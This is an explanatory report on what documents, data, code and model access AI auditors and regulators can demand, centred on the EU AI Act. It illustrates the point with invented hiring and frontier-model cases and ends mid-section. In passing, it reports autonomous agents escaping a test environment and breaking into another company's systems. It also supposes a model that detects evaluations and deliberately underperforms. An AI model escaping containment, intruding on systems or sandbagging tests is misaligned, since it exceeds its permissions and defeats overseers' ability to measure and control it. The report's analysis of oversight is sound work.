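# Access rights and inspection powers of AI oversight bodies in different jurisdictions

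## What counts as access to an AI system, and who can hold it?

Access rights and inspection powers legally entitle public authorities, and private auditors working under a statute, to examine AI systems and the companies that build them. An examiner may want documents, datasets, interviews with engineers or access to the model itself. The European Union and South Korea have passed general AI laws that contain such rights. California and New York have narrower laws aimed at developers of the most powerful models. The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on regulators set up for other purposes.

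Access and inspection powers matter because the developer holds most of the evidence. A safety inspector can buy a toaster and take it apart, but many leading AI models run only on computers the developer controls, and outsiders send in text and get text back.

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, sort auditors by what they can typically see. A company's own teams have full access to the system. Regulators and trusted outside auditors see some of the internals, and regulators sometimes see all of them. Academic researchers, campaign groups and ordinary users see only what the product returns. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, give the regulator much less access. In their account of how to investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong, an outside authority starts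 with inputs and outputs and needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see anything more. Legal powers probably explain much of the difference, because a regulator may see the internals if it can compel disclosure but otherwise starts with roughly the same access as the public.

### From published documents to the company's premises

Published documents are the shallowest kind of access. They include safety policies, regulatory filings and system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and risks. These documents give an examiner a company's claims to check, but they don't show what the company left out. Some omissions have good reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

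Internal documents (test reports, incident records, board minutes, approval emails, system logs) can show what a company knew and when. Internal access can also give an evaluator specific information that the public lacks. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of part of an Anthropic risk report, the non-profit evaluator METR used five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. However, internal documents cannot prove that the company has handed over everything relevant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and decision process.

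An examiner with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This shows how the system behaves on the inputs tested, but not why, or how it behaves on other inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being examined. The version tested matters, because the public product may refuse a dangerous request that the same model would fulfil without its safety training. Developers also update models without notice, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to keep transcripts, timestamps and version numbers.

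Training and test data show what the system learned from and whom the examples leave out, but not how the finished system will treat a new case. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's right to see datasets does not normally let an authority test the model on new data. The paper offers a method for explaining a system's decisions from the datasets alone.

Source code shows the instructions that programmers wrote, such as which fields of a form reach the model and what happens to the model's score afterwards. It cannot show what the model learned in training, which is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

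White-box access means being able to examine a model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it works. This can reveal abilities and behaviour that never appear in ordinary answers, but not how the company uses the model or who approved its release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also describes an intermediate "grey-box" level, where an evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train it further on chosen examples. Deeper access makes it easier to copy or steal a model, although the developer can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface.

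The term "white-box access" has no settled definition. Brundage and colleagues include training data in it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the term typically excludes training data. A statute that granted "white-box access" without listing what it covers would invite a dispute over whether training data is included. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, avoid the problem by putting code, documentation, data and internal test findings in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

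Examiners can learn from staff interviews how procedures work in practice and which documents to request. But they cannot verify the answers without records to compare them with.

Entry to premises lets officials find and secure material that the company did not hand over. It does not give them the expertise to interpret what they find, and the model may be running in a data centre in another country. Some evidence will also be gone before they arrive. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that activations, and the full text in a model's context when it acted, exist only briefly and that systems rarely save them.

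These steps don't have to come in order. An examiner can hold the weights without the training data, or read every internal report without ever querying the model. Time limits also matter. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, and they expect periods of up to three weeks to reveal mostly obvious vulnerabilities.

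The conditions under which a company shares information can matter as much as the information itself. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) grades information by sensitivity. Facts about a company's structure need only ordinary system access. For technical material, it recommends a clean room, an isolated environment for studying sensitive information, with time limits and monitored sessions. Such restrictions have a precedent in Apollo Research's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, where the evaluator could read the models' internal reasoning only at a capped rate.

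### Conformity assessment, audit, evaluation and inspection

People often mix up the names of four activities that use this access. One is the conformity assessment, in which a provider shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements. (In EU law, a "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) Under the EU's general product rules, as Brundage and colleagues describe them, many manufacturers do this themselves. They test against agreed standards, keep technical documentation, declare that the product complies and accept legal responsibility if it does not. For high-risk products a notified body, an organisation that a state has authorised for the purpose, reviews the design and runs tests.

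Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. An audit is meant to provide assurance that the company's statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. A model evaluation is narrower and measures what a model can do or tends to do, for example by setting it several hundred hacking tasks and counting the successes. The result may feed into an audit. In an inspection, officials use a legal power to look at records, systems or premises and find out whether a company is obeying the law. The company does not choose the inspector or set the agenda.

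Timing is a poor way to distinguish evaluation, auditing, conformity assessment and inspection. Vadlamani and colleagues place evaluation before a system's release and auditing after it, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun place auditing before release. It is safer to ask who is acting and what follows from a bad result. The same hacking test could appear in all four activities. If the provider runs it for a conformity assessment, failure can keep the product off the market. An auditor might repeat it to check a figure the company published, and a research institute might run it to learn what the model can do. If an official orders the test during an inspection, the result may lead to a fine or a recall.

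### A regulator's powers, a statutory duty, or consent

Access has three possible sources, and much of the difference between countries lies in how they combine them.

One source of access is a regulator's legal power to demand documents, question people or enter buildings, usually backed by a penalty for refusal. In regulator-led auditing, an authority uses these powers and decides whom to examine, when and about what. It can follow up a complaint or arrive unannounced, but its staffing limits how many companies it can examine. Brundage and colleagues, who observe that governments typically do not conduct audits directly, would rather have private auditors do most of the work. They argue that this spreads authority more widely, makes politically motivated investigations less likely and allows salaries that attract specialists.

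In statute-based auditing, the law sets who must be audited, how often and against which requirements, and the company usually hires the auditor. An audit doesn't require any prior suspicion, so it also reaches companies that have attracted no complaints. But the auditor depends on its client for income, and requirements written in advance can miss a new kind of fault.

Most regimes combine checks required by law with investigations at an authority's discretion. The EU AI Act sets requirements and, for some systems, requires a notified body to check compliance before sale. Authorities handle later investigations and choose their own targets.

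The remaining source is voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and can limit or end. This access can be extensive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require narrow redactions.

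Other agreements set tighter limits on access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out protocols for the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees and the timing of publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project confined to the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months and, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), secured the right to explain the limits on its work publicly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. No common standard exists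 to settle such disagreements, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

When access depends on a company's consent, the company can limit it even after an accident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. An authority with its own powers might have set different questions, but it would have needed the legal means to pursue them.

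### Two invented cases

Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and a large employer uses it. EU law calls the employer a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. After a year, someone in the personnel department notices how few women reach an interview. The software shortlisted 200 of 1,000 male applicants (20%) and 150 of 1,000 female applicants (15%), so the women's selection rate was 0.75 times the men's. Under the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

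The developer replies that men and women with the same score performed equally well once hired, and both statements can be true. Vadlamani and colleagues recall a similar dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false alarm rates differed between Black and white defendants, and the developer answered that the scores met a different standard of fairness, calibration across groups. An examiner therefore needs to establish which measure matters under the law before deciding what data to request.

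A rejected applicant would want her own score and the reasons for it. The employer has records of who applied, who was shortlisted and who was hired, but probably cannot see inside the software. An equality regulator would want those records broken down by sex, and black-box access to submit pairs of applications identical except for signs of the applicant's sex. A product regulator would ask the developer for the training data, the technical documentation and perhaps the source code, to see whether a career break lowers the score. Few of them would start with the weights. Goyal and colleagues' experiments support those priorities, since data and computing power mattered more than model access in their fairness audits.

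In the other case, a developer releases a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Its system card mentions no unusual skill at hacking. A former employee then tells an authority that the model broke into well-defended company networks without human help during internal tests.

Businesses that have built products on the model would want to know whether the story is true, but they would learn little from their own queries. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a released model can hide the upper limit of its abilities. The authority would want the internal test reports, including those on earlier versions, and interviews with the people who ran the tests. It would also want its own evaluators to test a version without the safety training. Even those tests might not show whether the story is true if the model can detect a test and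 perform below its ability. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists this evaluation awareness among the limits of late testing. Evaluation awareness is one reason to ask for white-box access as well.

The developer could fairly object that detailed test transcripts might help an attacker, and insist that officials read them in a secure room. The authority has more reason to consider entering the premises than in the hiring case, because a company that has concealed a test result may also delete it. The former employee may be the only person outside the company who knows which report to ask for.

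## What must providers in the EU document and prove before a product is sold?

Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the EU AI Act because hiring is one of the sensitive uses subject to the Act's full product requirements. The provider must document the system, test it and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider of a general-purpose model must also prepare documents, but can release the model without prior approval.

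Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which also include biometrics, credit scoring and the administration of justice. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside assessment under an EU product law listed in Annex I.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give two main reasons for the delay: technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to the adopted articles in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*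 (2026).

Systems already on the market by those dates need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that first sells its ranking software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version to private employers indefinitely, but software intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Few vendors are likely to leave such software unchanged for long, but the rule gives them a reason to release before the deadline.

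### What goes into the file

The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to write the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date, and its text of *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. The vendor of the ranking software would have to describe the software's intended purpose, general logic and main design choices, and what it optimises for, which might be predicted performance or resemblance to past hires. The vendor would also have to explain where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them.

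The file must include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It must give the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, along with the system's accuracy for specific groups of people. Other parts cover computing resources, human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management, later changes and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

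Most of this is description. Annex IV requires an account of the training data but not the data themselves, and it lists neither source code nor model weights. It also sets no pass mark. The hiring vendor might report only that men and women with the same score performed equally well and, as Annex IV requires, explain why it considers that metric appropriate. Whoever assesses the file would have to notice that it omits women's lower selection rate.

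By the time an examiner reads a signed test report, some of the data behind it may also have been deleted. To test for bias by ethnicity, a provider needs data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The Omnibus allows this use only under strict conditions, including that the provider delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The documents themselves last much longer. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 18*, the provider must keep the following at the disposal of national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market:

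- the technical documentation
- the records of its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI systems
- any decisions by a notified body, and records of the changes that body approved
- the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system meets the requirements

High-risk systems must also record logs automatically, but according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these must be kept for only six months at a minimum. In the hiring example, a year passed before anyone noticed how few women reached an interview. By then, the vendor would still have its pre-launch test reports, but the logs of the earliest applications might be gone.

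An authority can obtain all this by making a reasoned request. *Article 21* (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*) requires the provider to supply everything necessary to demonstrate conformity, in a language the authority can easily understand. The provider must also give access to the logs, but only those under its control. If the employer runs the ranking software on its own computers, the authority may have to ask the employer for them.

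### When the provider assesses itself

The vendor of the ranking software carries out its own conformity assessment, a procedure called internal control. The Future of Life Institute's text of *Annex VI* reduces it to three checks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
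3. It verifies that the actual design and development process, and the monitoring planned for after the sale, match the documentation.

The last check comes closest to an audit, because someone has to compare the paperwork with what the engineers did. But Annex VI does not require new tests or checkers who are independent of the people who built the system. No authority or outside assessor takes part. The provider then draws up its declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

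A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale, as long as the provider planned the changes and described them in the original file. A vendor that had documented a yearly retraining on new hiring data could retrain without repeating the assessment. Changing what the software optimises for would probably count as a substantial modification.

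### When a notified body assesses the system

The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for assessment by a notified body. The provider applies to a body of its choice and submits the technical documentation and a description of its quality management system. It must also declare that it has not filed the same application with another body, which makes it harder to try several and use the most lenient assessment.

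The notified body decides whether the quality management system is adequate and then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can demand further evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.

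The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have been tried and proved insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request, and EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. Annex VII does not mention source code. Leaving the model until last would make sense for a hiring tool, since the data and some well-chosen tests would probably expose most faults. It is more awkward for a system with hidden behaviour, because the body must argue that ordinary testing cannot establish conformity before it has seen the internals.

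If the system passes, the body issues a certificate. If it fails, the body must give detailed reasons, and if the failure is over training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The provider must report any planned change that could affect compliance. After certification, the body carries out periodic audits and may run more tests during them. The provider must let it into the premises where the system is designed, developed and tested. The body's leverage is the certificate, which the provider needs to complete the assessment. Annex VII gives the body no power to impose fines.

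### Which products take which route

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Hiring, credit and the other uses in Annex III (points 2 to 8) | The provider |
| Medical devices and other products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI requirements added |
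| Machinery, aircraft and other products under Annex I, Section B | Whoever the product law requires; most of the AI Act does not apply directly |

When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on the market) takes the notified body's place. Under a rule added by the Omnibus, if a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission is generally responsible for the outside assessment and must entrust it to a notified body.

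The Omnibus also changed the rules for Section A products. The original Article 43 already subjected these products to Annex VII's provisions on data, tests and model access. The adopted text adds an assessment of the quality management system, periodic audits and access to premises. It also confirms that an AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Where the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves by following harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

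A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform once the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute. Both were still late in July 2026, according to the Omnibus's recitals, although a draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, had been published. The law firm CMS dates that draft to 30 October 2025.

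If the relevant standards do not exist, a notified body must assess biometric systems. A hiring vendor still assesses its own system and only has to describe the solutions it adopted instead, so the systems with the least outside scrutiny are also assessed without a common benchmark.

Notified bodies already authorised under Section A product laws may temporarily assess AI systems if they meet certain conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals describe this temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it ends about six months before the requirements for Annex I products begin, so manufacturers could be left waiting if their medical device assessor lacks the new designation by then. To speed up designation, the Omnibus allows a single application where the product law provides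 for one.

### Smaller firms and machinery

The Omnibus gives smaller firms limited relief. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and now also "small mid-caps" (companies that have outgrown that category), may present the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. The firms still have to cover the items in Annex IV. The Act originally let only microenterprises simplify parts of their quality management system, and the Omnibus extends this to all SMEs without partner or linked companies. Small mid-caps do not get that concession, although the Act requires authorities to consider a provider's size.

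Machinery moved from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which takes it out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the separate Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list of rules they must reflect omits Articles 18 and 21 and Annex VII, so access to documents, data and models for AI in machinery will depend on machinery law. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

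### Is self-assessment enough?

In seven of the eight Annex III categories, providers judge for themselves whether their systems comply. A vendor of hiring software chooses the tests, writes the reports, decides whether the results are good enough and profits from the sale. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and providers can conclude for themselves that their product qualifies. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so the hiring vendor cannot use it. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration duty but shortened the entry.

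Defenders of the arrangement can reply that authorities can check afterwards. The vendor must create the file before anyone complains, and its staff must sign the test reports. A vendor that never tested for discrimination must either admit this when an authority asks or forge the evidence. This is a stronger deterrent than a general promise to build fair software.

However, the deterrent works only if an authority asks for the file. Annex VI does not require the provider to send it to one, and delays in setting up national authorities were one reason the duties were postponed. An authority that does ask will start with the tests the provider chose to run, and by then the software may have ranked thousands of applicants.

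Sending every Annex III system to a notified body would not be a simple remedy either. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven categories, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Neither can be judged well before the duties apply. For now, self-assessment of hiring software is justified only to the extent that authorities are ready to inspect the provider's documentation.

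### General-purpose models

General-purpose models do not need a conformity assessment. The Act defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the definition unchanged. The developer in the second invented case can therefore release its model without a certificate, notified body or CE marking. An application built on the model may still be high-risk and need an assessment.

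The model provider's duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

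The documentation for the AI Office is more detailed than the information for other companies. Prighter's text of *Annex XI* covers the model's architecture and number of parameters, its design and training methods, the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption. It also covers the origin, selection and quantity of the data, and methods for detecting bias. Mishcon de Reya's text of *Annex 12* (Annex XII of the Act) concentrates on what a company needs to use the model, such as its inputs and outputs, software requirements and acceptable uses. It includes the type and origin of the training data but not computing power, energy use or the reasons for design choices. Providers may also protect trade secrets in what they give other companies.

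Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if the models' weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose advanced capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The usual threshold for systemic risk is more than 10^25 computing operations in training, although Taylor Wessing notes that a provider can argue that its model does not present such risks.

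*Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail or misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Annex XI requires them to document their evaluation methods and results. In the second invented case, the documentation should therefore include the internal test in which the model broke into company networks, even though the developer left it out of the system card.

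Article 53 requires the provider to give the AI Office the documentation on request, not to submit it for approval, so the Office may not see it before release. Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so a provider can satisfy that part of the documentation without an outside evaluator.

Many providers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and Digital Policy Alert counts twelve commitments in them. The Code also includes a standard form for documenting a model. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Providers that do not sign must show that they comply in other ways.

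About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the Commission's AI code, while Meta had announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signing the code is not equivalent to passing an assessment. The Omnibus's recitals confirm that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, do not create a presumption of conformity.

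Both sets of duties can apply when the hiring vendor builds its software on another company's model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the model provider and the system provider can have separate obligations. The vendor remains responsible for the high-risk system, but it cannot fully document a model it did not train. The amended Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply.

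Article 25 also makes a vendor the provider of a high-risk system if it turns somebody else's general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. The chatbot's original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its chatbot into a high-risk system.

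## What can national authorities in the EU demand to see?

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a national authority will be able to demand a provider's full documentation and the datasets used to develop a high-risk system. It can demand the source code only if other methods are not enough. It can also inspect without warning, buy the product under a false name and take it apart. It is less clear whether the authority can make a provider open the running system for testing.

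### Which authority investigates

Market surveillance authorities hold most of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 74* and the Act's amended Article 75 divide oversight of high-risk systems among these authorities and the AI Office.

| System | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products under Annex I, Section A | The regulator already responsible for the product, unless the state names another |
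| Systems that a regulated financial institution sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services | The financial supervisor, unless the state names another |
| Systems for policing, migration, justice and democratic processes, including biometrics for those purposes | The data protection authority, or another body with equivalent independence |
| Systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
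| Most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| Hiring, education and other remaining uses | Whichever authority the state designates |

A bank can therefore answer to two authorities. Its financial supervisor would examine its credit-scoring system, but probably not its hiring software, which isn't directly connected with a financial service. In Ireland, the Workplace Relations Commission would probably oversee the hiring software. *Ready Set Regulate Ireland's New National AI Office and Competent Authorities* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) lists it as one of fifteen authorities.

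The 2026 Omnibus gave the AI Office its exclusive role, which also covers AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. If a hiring vendor belonged to the same group as the model's developer, a national authority that suspected a breach would have to send the AI Office a reasoned request. It might then wait four months to learn whether the Office intended to act. The national authority would still supervise an employer outside the group.

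Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, have a separate right under Article 77 to obtain any information or documentation that exists under the Act if they need it for their work. The original text let them request it themselves and only inform the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, they must ask that authority, which has to get the material from the provider or deployer where necessary, without undue delay. The extra step could slow them down, but the Omnibus's recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirm that they keep any power under other laws to question companies directly.

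### How many authorities exist

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves notified bodies, by 17 June 2026. Twelve had made partial progress. Germany, for example, had a bill that still needed approval from both chambers of parliament. Six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated neither authority. All 27 had named their fundamental rights bodies.

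The Commission's own list of national contact points was shorter, with eight entries in March (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A copy of the list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that fail to designate an authority.

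Even the count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark, where a law designating the Agency for Digital Government took effect in August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. By contrast, CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a very large number, probably because existing product regulators take on AI duties under Article 74.

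These counts don't measure the authorities' funding or staffing. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 70 AI Act* requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, but a country can count as having designated an authority before it has hired anyone able to examine a training dataset.

### Documents and datasets

Suppose the ranking software from the invented hiring case first goes on sale in January 2028, after the high-risk duties begin. A German vendor built the software on another company's general-purpose model. An Irish employer buys it, and a year later a rejected applicant complains to the Workplace Relations Commission about how few women reach the shortlist.

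Article 74(12) entitles the Irish authority to "full access" to the vendor's documentation and its training, validation and test data. The vendor may have to provide remote access where appropriate, with security safeguards. The authority may ask only for relevant material that it needs to do its job. This is the first point at which it has to justify a request, and the complaint and the gap in selection rates should be enough. Officials could then check whether the past hires in the training data were mostly men, and whether the vendor ever tested its software's results by sex.

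Article 74(12) binds only providers. To get the employer's records of who applied and who was shortlisted, the authority would use Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. It lets authorities demand documents, data and technical information about a product from any "economic operator", wherever the company stores them, and take copies (EUR-Lex, 2024). Article 74 of the AI Act extends that term to everyone with duties under the Act, including deployers.

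### Source code

The documents might not explain the gap. The file might describe how the model scores an application but not what the software does with the score before ranking the candidates. A few lines of ordinary code could deduct points for time out of work, and the training data would not show that deduction.

To see the code, the authority must make a reasoned request and meet both conditions in Article 74(13):

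1. It needs the source code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

Under the first condition, the authority must tie its request for the code to a product requirement in the Act, such as the duty to examine training data for bias or to describe the system's logic accurately. An authority that wanted the code only to prove unlawful discrimination under equality law would not meet this condition.

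The vendor is most likely to contest the second condition, since it can nearly always propose one more test. But the authority doesn't have to run every conceivable test, because the condition is also met if the earlier checks proved insufficient. In the hiring case, the authority could show that the documentation leaves a step unexplained and that the data cannot explain it either. Article 74 sets no deadline for the vendor's answer and names nobody to settle a dispute, so a determined vendor could probably take the matter to a national court.

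Neither paragraph mentions model weights. A notified body can examine a trained model and its parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 has no matching provision for the authority that later checks the notified body's work. An authority that wanted the weights would have to argue that they count as "data or information" on the product's technical aspects under Article 14(4).

### Inspections, samples and reverse engineering

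Article 14(4) lists the minimum powers that every member state must give its authorities. They can demand documents, open investigations on their own initiative, ask about the supply chain, inspect without notice and enter business premises to obtain evidence. They can also acquire samples of a product, including under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them. Member states may let authorities recover the cost of testing from a company whose product breaks the rules.

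Authorities must use all these powers proportionately, fitting their measures to the purpose of the investigation and to the actual or potential harm. A member state may also require an authority to apply to a court before using a particular power, so the same inspection could need a judge's approval in one country but not in another.

For AI, Article 74(5) adds that authorities may inspect and take samples remotely. How much a sample reveals depends on where the software runs. If the vendor hosts it, the authority gets an account with black-box access. If the employer has installed it on its own computers, technicians could examine the files and perhaps recover parts of the code or the model.

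It is unclear whether national authorities could use reverse engineering to bypass the two source-code conditions. The Omnibus's recitals forbid the AI Office to use a general power to escape the limits on a more specific one. They don't extend this prohibition to national authorities, but a court might well apply the same reasoning to them.

### Can an authority query the model?

According to *Rule of Thumb*, Article 74(12) gives regulators a system's outputs on fixed inputs but no predictions on new ones. This is right about predictions but slightly overstates regulators' access, because the paragraph does not mention outputs. It mentions application programming interfaces, the usual way for one program to query another, but only as a means of reaching the documentation and datasets.

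The difference matters in the hiring case, because an authority with only the datasets cannot submit matched pairs of applications and compare the scores.

However, Article 74(12) applies in addition to the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, and that regulation's power to acquire samples fills much of the gap. An official could open an account under a cover identity and submit invented applications. Article 74 treats every AI system within the Act's scope as a product, and remote sampling would make little sense if it excluded hosted software. Both points weigh against any objection a vendor might make that an account is not a "sample" because the regulation was written with physical goods in mind. A cover identity may not work where a vendor sells only to large companies after long negotiations. The authority could instead ask the employer to submit the test applications through its existing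 account.

Article 77(3), which also appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, offers another route. If a fundamental rights body cannot establish an infringement from the documentation, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system. The body must give reasons for its request, and the authority must carry out the testing within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. Such testing would be hard to do without querying the system.

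The criticism is therefore too strong as a description of EU law as a whole, but there is a real weakness. None of these provisions clearly requires a vendor to provide a test interface, lift its usage limits or restore the version that ranked last year's applicants. The AI Office, by contrast, can order companies under its supervision to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The Omnibus presents this power as an addition to the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, so a vendor's lawyers would argue that national authorities lack it.

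An authority that cannot query the system could still learn something from past decisions by using the method in *Rule of Thumb*. The researchers had an OpenAI model screen CVs for an IT job, then worked out which words and personal characteristics best predicted its choices. Race, gender and political orientation mattered very little. An authority could apply the same method to the employer's records. It might find that career breaks predict rejection, but this would not prove that removing the break from a CV would change the result, and paired applications would be a better test of that.

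### When another authority or company holds the evidence

The Irish authority may struggle to enforce its demands against a German vendor. Under Article 22 of Regulation 2019/1020, after making all appropriate efforts itself, it can ask its German counterpart for help, if Germany has one. The German authority must investigate as needed and, within 30 days, supply the information it considers relevant. It can refuse if the Irish authority has not shown why the information is necessary, or if the work would substantially impair its own activities.

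Some of the missing facts may concern the general-purpose model underneath the software. The vendor did not train that model and may not know, for instance, whether its developer tested it for sex bias. Article 75 allows a national authority to ask the AI Office for such information if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself, and it must give reasons for its request. The AI Office can enforce access and must pass on the information within 30 days.

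The AI Office decides what information is relevant, so the national authority may not receive everything it asked for. The authority will also need to show that the vendor could not supply the information. The vendor's written agreement with the model's developer would be good evidence, because it should set out what information the developer must provide.

### What follows a finding of risk

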